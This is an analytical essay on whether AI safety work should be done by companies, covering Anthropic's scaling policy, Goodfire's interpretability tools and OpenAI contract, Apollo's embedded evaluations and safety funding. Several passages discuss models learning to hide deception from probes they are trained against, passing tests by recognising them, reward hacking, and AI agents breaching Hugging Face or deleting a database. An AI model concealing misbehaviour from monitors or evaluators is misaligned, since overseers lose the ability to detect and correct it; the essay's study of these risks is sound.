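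Anthropic acknowledged in *Core views* that its work on making models more helpful and honest is often economically valuable. It defended reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method CarperAI had spread, as real safety research, arguing that later safety methods built on it. The defense is reasonable, but it means a larger safety budget can also pay for a more capable product. Interpretability and tests for deception are easier to count as safety work, since they aim mainly to find out what a model is doing.

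In the same essay, Anthropic said that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, it would collect evidence that existing methods could not prevent a catastrophe and try to persuade institutions to stop the development of dangerous systems. It also wrote that it should assume it might be in this situation until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Critics can fairly ask how this assumption affects the company's behavior, since it has continued to train new models, each larger or better than the last.

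### Influence over rivals, and what they would have done anyway

Anthropic's defenders also credit it with changing how other companies behave. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, calls the RSP a likely catalyst for similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, many AI companies' commitments in Seoul, and SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety protocols. Rivals might well have ignored a similar document from a charity with no model of its own. However, the same post argues that Anthropic presented its policy misleadingly, because the RSP did not strictly require a pause and the author did not expect the company to pause in practice. Any rival policies copied from the RSP would have the same weakness.

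Influence can also speed up development. In 2023, one LessWrong reader already feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded with safety in mind, were accelerating AI by racing each other.

The remaining defense is that others would have built equally capable models anyway. No developer keeps the lead for long, so any one Claude release probably made its capabilities available only months before a rival would have. But OpenAI and Google set their schedules and budgets partly in response to Anthropic, so without Anthropic their models might also have come later. This problem is far more serious for Anthropic than it was for EleutherAI, because Anthropic is one of only a few developers at the frontier.

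It is also hard to say what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders had led the work on GPT-3. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it might have moved faster with less competition. If they had left AI research altogether, the frontier would probably be further back. Anthropic could therefore have advanced the frontier by anything from a little to more than a year, and the public evidence does not narrow this range much. An effect close to zero is hard to believe, however, because the company's sales have grown so fast and its models have ranked first.

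### The abandoned pause and the call to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

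Critics had long predicted that Anthropic would give up such a commitment once it became expensive, and Futurism said the change flagrantly contradicted the company's reason for existing. Anthropic had made smaller changes before. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a journalist reported that it might have abandoned an early promise about safeguards for future models. Anthropic had marked that change in a copy of the policy but had not highlighted it in its list of revisions.

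Kaplan's argument is still a serious one. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the frontier would advance almost as fast and a less careful company might lead it. But the argument weakens as Anthropic's lead grows, because a pause by the leading developer delays the frontier by at least the length of its lead. The new policy allows for this by making a pause depend on a significant lead. Much therefore depends on what counts as significant, and whether a lead of five points on an index would be enough.

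On September 12, 2026, Amodei argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. A defender of Anthropic can point out that he published it six weeks before the company made public its plans to sell shares, when a call to slow down could have frightened investors. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman's promise is some evidence for Anthropic's claim that it influences its rivals, though only on the least demanding part of the proposal.

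A critic can reply that Anthropic took on only that part itself. According to Mowshowitz, the company makes clear in its S-1 that it will not slow down alone and that the rest has to apply across the industry. This position fits Kaplan's reasoning, but it also lets Anthropic call for restraint while it trains the next model.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. In the same statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Unlike the February policy, this promise has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic could not follow both the policy and the promise if OpenAI or Google released a stronger model while it still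 had doubts about its own.

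## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability tools

Amodei's promise to wait until Anthropic is confident in its systems depends on someone being able to tell whether a system is safe. Goodfire, a San Francisco company in which Anthropic owns a small stake, sells tools meant to help with that. It helps customers find out what their own models have learned and change it. Aligned AI also meant to sell a method, but Goodfire has taken its method to a frontier developer, agreeing in November 2026 to help OpenAI monitor training runs.

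### The company and its products

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* dates the founding to June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at a recruiting startup, and McGrath had started DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a model's internal parts. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, like Elicit and Anthropic. When it announced its first investment that August, it listed reducing catastrophic risks as one of its aims.

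| Date | Raised | Lead investor | Some other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed |
| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire has raised $207 million in total, about twenty times what Conjecture is known to have raised. It announced its latest round, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Amodei endorsed the company in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. Anthropic contributed only $1 million to that round, or 2%, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

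Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let users inspect and adjust a model's internal features. Its current platform, Silico, adds an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. Businesses pay $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Goodfire also sends its own engineers to work on customers' models, and those contracts can easily reach $1 million, about as much as 83 Silico users bring in over a year.

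### How to read a concept and change it

A language model consists of artificial neurons, which take numerical values as the model processes text. Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts. But they found that concepts more often correspond to patterns across many neurons. The simplest tool for finding such a pattern is a linear probe.

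Suppose a model has only three neurons, and a researcher records their values while the model makes true and false statements. In this invented example the averages are (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for false statements and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) for true ones. The difference, (0.8, 0, 0.4), is the direction that stands for falsehood. To check a new statement, the researcher multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A statement with the values (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) scores

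0.7 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.72

The average false statement scores 0.92 and the average true one 0.12. The new statement is closer to the false ones, so the probe flags it.

The researcher can also use the direction to change what the model does. Subtracting half of it from the neurons' values gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), which scores 0.32, on the truthful side. If the model relies on this pattern when it makes things up, its next words should change. The model may not rely on it, because a probe can pick up a pattern that merely accompanies falsehood. Real models also have thousands of values to record at each step, and their patterns seldom match a single concept. Researchers once labeled a pattern "God" and then found that it also responded to text with no logical connection to religion.

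Adjusting neurons in this way affects a model only while it runs. Goodfire also wants to use such patterns during training, which changes the weights. In Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of a model that practices arithmetic on text written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches it both the arithmetic and the slang. Goodfire breaks the proposed change to the weights into labeled parts, so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. Simply deleting the slang part fails because the model learns the slang another way, but McGrath writes that other algorithms avoid this problem.

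### Halving a model's invented claims

Goodfire's best-known training result concerns hallucinations, statements that a language model makes up. The experiment worked roughly like this:

1. Researchers trained a probe to recognize hallucinations from a model's internal activity.
2. They kept a frozen copy of the model, whose weights would not change, and ran the probe on that copy.
3. They trained the original model by reinforcement learning, using the probe's readings of its answers as the reward.

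Goodfire reports that this cut hallucinations by half. According to its *Understand and debug your AI model*, the method did not lower the model's scores on standard benchmarks and cost about a ninetieth as much per intervention as the usual alternative, which is to have a second language model judge each answer.

These are the company's own figures, and a model that makes many errors will still make many after the number is halved. The lower cost may matter more, because it lets a developer check far more answers. Ought had to prepare several rounds of better examples to reduce the false claims in Elicit's summaries, and a cheap probe might have saved Ought some of that work.

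### Better control and better models

A model that invents half as many facts is both safer and a better product. Goodfire advertises both benefits, which makes the overlap more explicit there than at Conjecture or Aligned AI. McGrath writes that developers could train models on fewer examples and get "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement from the same amount of computing. He also wants methods "relevant to the frontier". If he is right, a developer could use Goodfire's tools to build a stronger model on the same budget, which would be capability spillover.

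Silico could also contribute to capability spillover through its agent, which automates part of the work of machine learning researchers. McGrath writes that Goodfire is not trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and he repeated this as a commitment on LessWrong. But the commitment covers only Goodfire's own work, and a customer that does have that goal could still use the agent to speed up its research.

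McGrath argues that other companies are racing toward superintelligence anyway, so Goodfire should speed up the alignment methods that might keep pace with them. Like Aligned AI, Goodfire can also argue that its method lets a developer correct a model without making it more skillful. That argument holds as long as developers use the tools this way. But a customer in a hurry could use them mostly to raise a model's scores, and Goodfire sets no limit on this in its essay.

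### Can a model learn to hide from the probe?

Soon after the essay appeared, critics raised a different objection, calling Goodfire's plan an instance of "the Most Forbidden Technique", which is to train a model against the same tool that people use to check it. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes the danger that when a developer detects and penalizes bad thoughts, the model will learn to have them in a form the detector misses.

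This would be hard to notice. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 test conversations, and a probe catches 80 of them. The developer trains the model against the probe, runs the probe again, and finds nothing. Training may have removed the 80 cases the probe could detect, leaving 20, or it may have taught the model to represent deception differently, leaving all 100. The developer needs another tool to tell which happened.

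In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a thread on the same site, a commenter expected Goodfire to make interpretability harder overall. The commenter said the lab's "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. Others thought this misunderstood the business, and one said every example they had seen with a real customer involved something else.

#### Goodfire's reply

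McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in the way critics describe, but he argues that the frozen copy helps. Because the probe reads the copy's neurons, the model cannot raise its reward by rearranging its own neurons and has to write different text. In Goodfire's experiments, the method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations inside the trained model.

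This is useful evidence about hallucinations but weaker evidence about deception in a more capable model. The frozen copy prevents one way of evading the probe, but such a model might still evade it by learning to write deceptive text that the copy processes as if it were honest.

Amodei had proposed keeping interpretability as a test set, a check that developers never train on. McGrath suggests a compromise in which developers use fast interpretability tools in training and keep slower, more thorough ones for a final test. How well this works depends on how different the tools are. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of faults. If both rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models store concepts, they could miss the same 10%. McGrath acknowledges this limit and calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical. In the LessWrong thread, he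 said he would endorse using such techniques in a risky situation like a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution to this problem.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post written in response to the criticism, argues that many safety researchers already study training methods that use model internals, and that research is the only way to learn whether these methods help. The author also thought the methods would be very inconvenient to use in current frontier models. A commenter replied that critics did not object to the research, but worried that Goodfire might be paid to help frontier companies use the methods. The author would have been surprised if Goodfire planned to do this.

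An experiment on a small model risks very little and could show whether the frozen copy works. Selling the method to a frontier developer before anyone has solved the testing problem would be much riskier, so McGrath's condition is sensible. But it limits only what he endorses, and Goodfire has no obvious way to stop a customer's engineers from training against a probe once they know how.

### What the investment has paid for

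Much of Goodfire's research would interest even safety researchers who dislike its business. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) studies models that collect a reward without doing the task their developers intended. It reports an internal signal that accompanies this behavior and describes probes that detect it as it happens. The same month, Ai2, a research institute with fully open models, described how Goodfire had used those models to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the broader gains from the training.

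An October essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher formerly at OpenAI, drew the most attention. He argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had thought. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, a seemingly random combination. Cammarata found that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell, and concluded that it detected pointy things.

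He then examined GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons. This time he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference, though a change in method might explain some of it. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz called the work a solid contribution but warned that the old and new figures are not directly comparable.

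Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that understanding neurons one at a time could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that is harmless alone might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with others. Several people at OpenAI called the essay a historic moment, while some interpretability specialists, including Leo Gao, were much less impressed. The result is probably progress in describing models, but it is too early to say whether it makes any of them safer.

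### OpenAI and the other customers

Most of the partners Goodfire has named work on science and medicine. The Arc Institute used Goodfire's tools to study Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire also examined a biological model from Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It is working with the Mayo Clinic as well. The Japanese company Rakuten has a more ordinary use for the tools, detecting personal data in several languages, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Goodfire also took a model that designs materials, gave it feedback based on its own internal activity, and reported about 30% more viable candidates. These capability gains are in narrow fields and would do little for a developer of general models.

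Goodfire announced in 2025 that it wanted to work with frontier developers. An opportunity came after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer as staff tried to understand what had caused a series of security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

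IT之家 reports that an OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Selling to several developers means that any safety benefits from the tools can reach more than one company, but any capability gains will spread just as widely.

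The two companies agreed to work together anyway. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Goodfire as one of four organizations that will examine its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs, look for the causes of unwanted behavior and help improve alignment. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings, though Goodfire plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", as he put it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

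At least one frontier developer, OpenAI, now uses Goodfire's tools on models in training, which is close to what the critics feared. The published terms do not mention training a model against Goodfire's probes, but the phrase "improve alignment" is broad enough to allow it. If OpenAI does this, McGrath's condition about frontier training runs will apply, and outsiders will need to know what test OpenAI has kept separate.

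There is no public evidence that Goodfire has sped up a frontier model. The agreement with OpenAI is too recent to have had much effect, and Goodfire's published training results come from much less demanding settings. Before November 2026, Goodfire's effect on the frontier was probably close to zero.

Goodfire's counterfactual acceleration of AI development could grow even if nobody used its tools to raise a model's scores. Suppose OpenAI finds a fault that would take it three months to trace, but Goodfire's tools trace it in one. If OpenAI would have held the model back until it understood the fault, the model comes out two months earlier. If OpenAI would have released the model anyway, the tools make the release safer but no earlier. Goodfire therefore accelerates careful customers the most, even though they gain the least safety from its tools.

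### Selling tests instead

Apollo Research, another of the four organizations, sells tests of whether models secretly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. Testing improves a model less directly than Goodfire's tools do, because the developer still has to find a fix for any problem the tester reports.

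The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI can train a new version and have Apollo test it again. If OpenAI repeats this often enough, it selects for models that pass Apollo's tests, and some might pass by recognizing that they are being tested. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects how models behave. Repeated testing can therefore produce concealment too, though more slowly than a probe that scores every answer during training.

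A testing company also depends on its customer for access. In December 2026 Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had narrowed the whole assessment to part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial plan and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, judged the access insufficient and said Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

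## Whether products bring money, compute, feedback and staff that grants cannot

Goodfire raised its $207 million from investors within about eighteen months. No alignment charity could have counted on that much in 2022, which is largely why Conjecture turned to venture capitalists. BlueDot Impact's March 2026 essay *AI Safety Needs Startups* argues that companies still have the advantage in money, staff and information, and cites an estimate that venture capitalists put about $190 billion into AI in 2025. BlueDot trains people for AI safety work and also runs an incubator for founders, so it has some interest in the answer. Grants have grown a great deal since 2022, however, and the claim about money has weakened more than the other two.

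### Money

Two surveys of funders, Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), give enough figures to follow the growth of grants for AI safety:

| Period | Who gave | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $32 million |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Long-Term Future Fund | $80 million |
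| 2024 | All funders in McAleese's count | $111 million |
| 2025 | Funders in the bulletin | about $540 million |
| 2026 (expected) | Funders in the bulletin | about $1.8 billion |

The rows don't measure quite the same things, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, puts its own 2024 commitments at $168 million, while McAleese found $64 million. Even if the higher figure is right, total grants will have grown about eightfold in two years.

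The size of single grants has also changed. McAleese found a median AI safety grant of $257,000 at Open Philanthropy and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The funder also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, twelve days after first speaking with him. Leahy had complained that grantmakers were slow and demanding and would not give Conjecture $10 million. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, however, which makes him less risky to fund than Leahy was.

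A well-regarded team can therefore now raise as much from donors as Conjecture or Goodfire raised from investors. Donors still can't fund a company like Anthropic, whose revenue in one quarter of 2026 was more than nine times what the bulletin expects all these funders to give in the whole year.

Some of the new grant money comes from AI products. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million in 2026. A charity that accepts one of its grants adds almost nothing to spillover, because the foundation's shares are worth the same either way. Even critics of products who might hesitate over the source of the money could therefore see these grants as an alternative to selling products.

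#### What the collapse of FTX did

The best evidence that charities are fragile is FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022. Its Future Fund had been funding AI safety at a rate of more than $50 million a year, faster than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. The fund had given Ought $5 million to build Elicit. McAleese writes that many recipients of grants made after August 11 had to return the money. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis of the funding left after the collapse, doubted that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to assess the grants FTX would have made.

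However, a startup can depend on one rich backer just as a charity can, and FTX's largest recipient was a company. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news article from the following month, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations, and $500 million of that went to Anthropic. The others shared about $30 million, averaging a little over $400,000.

The company was protected because its investor had bought shares rather than made a gift. When an investor goes bankrupt, the court can sell the shares to somebody else without taking money from the company. It can recover a gift only by taking the money back from the charity. This is an advantage of selling shares, and it doesn't require a profitable product.

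Charities still rely heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the bulletin's total in 2025 and is expected to supply about 56% in 2026. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $200 million that year from donors other than its main one, across all its causes. Having more donors spreads the risk of one going bankrupt, but the same staff still advise on where the money goes.

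#### A group that could not raise a grant

Coordinal Research, which started in late 2024, wanted to build a platform where a researcher would describe a safety experiment in a sentence and AI agents would write the code, run it and report the results.

The two founders spent much of the first half of 2025 applying for grants and won none. In April an investor gave them $125,000, and they set up a company. One founder later explained that more than half of a sum that size goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest can pay two San Francisco salaries for no more than six months. He was spending about $5,000 a month of his own savings. Two partnerships ended within four months.

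In early 2026 he spent about $30,000 on computing and roughly tripled the platform's score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Coefficient Giving asked for a budget, and he proposed $1 million for a year. It declined in April, citing too little research experience, and by then he was exhausted and had mostly given up.

The field lost eighteen months of a capable engineer's work because donors were cautious, and his experience suggests that small sums can prolong a project without giving it a fair chance. Investors did not save the project either. He learned at a startup accelerator that they mostly wanted security software, and that strong funding would mean sacrificing much of the safety plan. Frontier developers' own coding tools soon did part of what his platform did. The platform also carried a spillover risk, because a system that is good at machine learning research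 can help capabilities researchers too. A funder might have been right to refuse on those grounds, although Coefficient Giving gave a different reason.

### Compute

Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was about five times the bulletin's estimate of all grants for the whole year. Donations cannot pay for training a frontier model. But most alignment experiments start from an already trained model, and researchers can download one for free that is a few months behind the best closed models.

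A large grant could cover the remaining costs. Coordinal's $30,000 paid for 17 complete runs of RE-Bench and another 77 runs of single tasks. If Redwood spent a hypothetical third of its new grant on computing, it would have nearly $12 million a year for it, about what Cottier estimated GPT-3's final training run cost. Coefficient Giving says it has encouraged its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

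Public programs have offered outside researchers less. McAleese lists a $20 million program run by an American science agency over 2023 and 2024, with a quarter of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Britain announced £100 million in 2023, but that money was for a government task force.

Automated research could make grants inadequate again. If AI agents do most of the experiments, a group can turn money directly into research by renting more processors. *The case for AGI safety products* predicted that a safety organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027, and that venture capital would usually arrive faster than grants. Redwood's grant of about $35 million a year falls within that range. Ten groups spending $100 million each would use up more than half of all expected grants, so companies with investors might then have an advantage they lack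 now.

Money doesn't buy access to a model during its training or before its release, and selling products doesn't reliably provide it unless the company owns the model. Redwood and Apollo both depended on OpenAI's permission for access. Redwood, which sells nothing, supplied one of the investigators who examined how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo, which has products, complained that OpenAI gave it too little access.

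### Feedback

BlueDot calls revenue "a reality check". A charity can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps persuading grantmakers, whereas a company with no customers finds out quickly. This is a fair criticism of research grants, but a company learns from a sale only that somebody wanted the product. An alignment researcher also needs to know how the system behaves when nobody is checking.

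Users are good at reporting faults that annoy them. Elicit's customers could open a paper and see that the summary had invented a claim. The Apollo post argues that ordinary users now encounter early versions of the failures that alignment researchers predicted. It cites a coding tool from Replit that deleted a customer's database. Fixes for such failures may carry over to stronger systems.

Other faults don't produce complaints:

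| Fault | What the user notices | Likely effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a fact | An error, if the user checks | Lower |
| The model flatters the user | A pleasant answer | Higher |
| The model encourages dependence | A product worth returning to | Higher |
| The model misbehaves only when unobserved | Nothing | None until somebody finds out |

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to judge their business plans, and 600 rate a frank model as helpful while 800 rate a flattering one as helpful. A company that trains on those ratings will make its model more flattering and see the change as an improvement. A researcher can detect the flattery without customers by giving the model the same weak plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the verdicts.

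Harm to people other than the customer is also easy to miss. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, an essay from April 2026, cites an estimate that xAI's Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, over 23,000 of them depicting children. The customers who requested those images got what they asked for, so their satisfaction revealed little about the harm. By the essay's account, xAI acted only after California's attorney general opened an investigation, and then restricted image generation to paying subscribers. The essay uses the case to show that companies respond to financial and legal pressure.

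A company with a product has evidence that outsiders lack. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only developers have incident reports, internal test results and records of how users interact with deployed models. The paper examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical use or invented facts. It lists flattery among the side effects that alignment research overlooks.

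These percentages measure what companies publish. A company may fix a fault without writing a paper about it, but then other developers can't learn from the fix. Strauss and colleagues also found that Anthropic's tool for studying conversations covered users of its app but not businesses that used the API. Having customers gave Anthropic the chance to learn from them, but it still had to choose to study how they used its products.

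For alignment research, a product's records of what the model did are more useful than customers' opinions. Strauss and colleagues want developers to give outside researchers access to such records. If developers agreed, a charity could study real use without selling anything, but developers have commercial and legal reasons to refuse.

### Staff

BlueDot argues that startups attract technical people whom a research charity would not, because they offer equity, prestige and the chance to build something widely used. Coefficient Giving now funds higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for staff. This narrows the pay gap, but startups still have an advantage in equity.

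Whether a startup's hires add to safety research depends on what they would have done otherwise. When Apollo Research was new, it had more good applicants than it could employ, and some could have worked at large software companies. A startup that created another safety job at that time probably brought somebody into the field. By 2026, Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them. In that situation, a startup is more likely to take researchers from another safety group, but BlueDot's argument explicitly assumes that companies add people to the field.

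Founders may be an exception. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers more recognition than people who build organizations, and Andon Labs, a safety startup, found builders hard to hire. A company could attract such people who would not take a research post. Grants can do this too. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to fund new safety organizations and hopes employees of frontier developers will leave to lead some of them.

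The pull toward capability work is easiest to see at Anthropic. Rough estimates from around 2023 put its median salary at $360,000, compared with $150,000 at Conjecture, and Anthropic's safety team at 10 to 40 of its 164 employees. That is about three to fifteen people doing other work for every safety researcher. Many of those people would have built AI for another company anyway, but some had probably joined because Anthropic cared about safety.

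Shares also give employees a reason to support whatever raises the company's value. Someone who owns 0.1% of a company gains $1 million if its value rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, whether the increase comes from a safety tool or a stronger model. But shares don't always stop employees from criticizing the company or leaving. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* reports that roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, saying that the company had given safety a lower priority. Their departure is evidence of personal integrity, but it also left a frontier developer with fewer safety researchers.

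### The comparison with computer security

*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* uses computer security as a model for AI safety. As break-ins became expensive, companies paid for protection, and firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew large by selling it. The essay predicts that AI safety will develop the same way, and faster if laws make unsafe products costly.

The sums could be large. The Apollo post puts computer security at about 5% to 10% of the information technology market. The same share of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion a year, or two to four times all expected grants. BlueDot's case for spending some of this outside the frontier developers is that a request to an AI application passes through several layers of software where a product could catch misuse, much as a card payment passes through several companies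 that can each stop fraud. It also argues that governments can more easily require safety measures once companies can buy them.

The comparison works for leaks, fraud and agents that damage a customer's files. The customer bears much of the loss, and these problems happen often enough for a buyer or an insurer to estimate the cost. It works less well for the disasters that people founded alignment startups to prevent. Most of the loss would fall on people who never bought the product, and there might be no later chance to apply the lesson. Andon Labs expects people to pay once they feel a problem, which may be too late. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* favors markets but concedes that the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems, need public investment and international cooperation.

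Security software also protects a computer without improving attackers' tools, whereas an alignment product can improve the very system its makers worry about, as Goodfire's training methods might. One reader of BlueDot's essay objected that unreliability is an important limit on AI's use, so fixing it could be dangerous. A co-author replied that money and appeals to national security drive the race, and that developers don't wait for alignment research. This reply addresses developers' motives reasonably well but leaves out customers, who do wait for products they can trust.

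The career adviser Kat Woods makes a more general objection in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* She thinks companies distort their founders' incentives "massively", because customers want to improve their own lives, while charities only "slightly distort" them, because the funders they have to please usually also want to improve the world. She advises founders to try a nonprofit first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned in a comment that a shift toward profit is hard to reverse, because some investors came only for the product and some employees only want to ship it. The April essay's author answered that a company can make trustworthiness part of what it sells, and that good policy can reward this. Both are possible, but good policy depends more on governments than on founders.

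### How often are safety startups diverted?

Another reader told BlueDot that safety companies almost inevitably make things worse. The author replied that they knew of too few examples to call this a pattern, and named Anthropic as the strongest. The author had been less cautious in the essay, writing that "many startups" with a strong safety thesis will drift into capability work or neighboring markets, and defending some of this drift as a sensible response to a bad original plan.

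The reply is right that there are too few examples to establish a pattern, but there are also too few to rule one out. Suppose a reviewer looks at Anthropic, Conjecture, Elicit, Aligned AI, Encultured AI and Goodfire and decides that commercial pressure diverted two of the six. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%. The sample isn't random, because people write about companies that succeed, fail publicly or cause a dispute.

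Several programs have supported safety startups, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, 5050 and def/acc. A researcher could sample every company that entered these programs in given years, including those that soon closed, so that later success or failure wouldn't affect which companies were studied. The sample would also need safety charities of the same age for comparison, since charities can drift from their original aims too. After at least three years, reviewers who didn't know which groups were companies and which were charities would judge what share of each group's work still served its original safety aim, and whether the rest was harmless or advanced capabilities.

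If 30% of companies and 10% of charities drifted into capability work (invented rates), the study would need about 60 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 20 of the 60 companies drifted, the confidence interval for the company rate would narrow to about 22% to 47%, which would be enough to settle whether drift is common among companies.

The rate of diversion would not settle whether startups do more harm than good, because the companies differ so much in size. If 59 small firms kept to their plans and the sixtieth became a frontier developer, the rate would be under 2%, but that one company's effect could still outweigh that of all the others. BlueDot's essay partly allows for this by acknowledging that a few failures among frontier developers could make the whole record strongly negative. It also calls charities' failures "mostly benign", since they usually waste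 only time, while a company can acquire vast resources and misuse them. A founder choosing between a charity and a company should therefore consider how large the company could become if it drifted, as well as how likely it is to drift.
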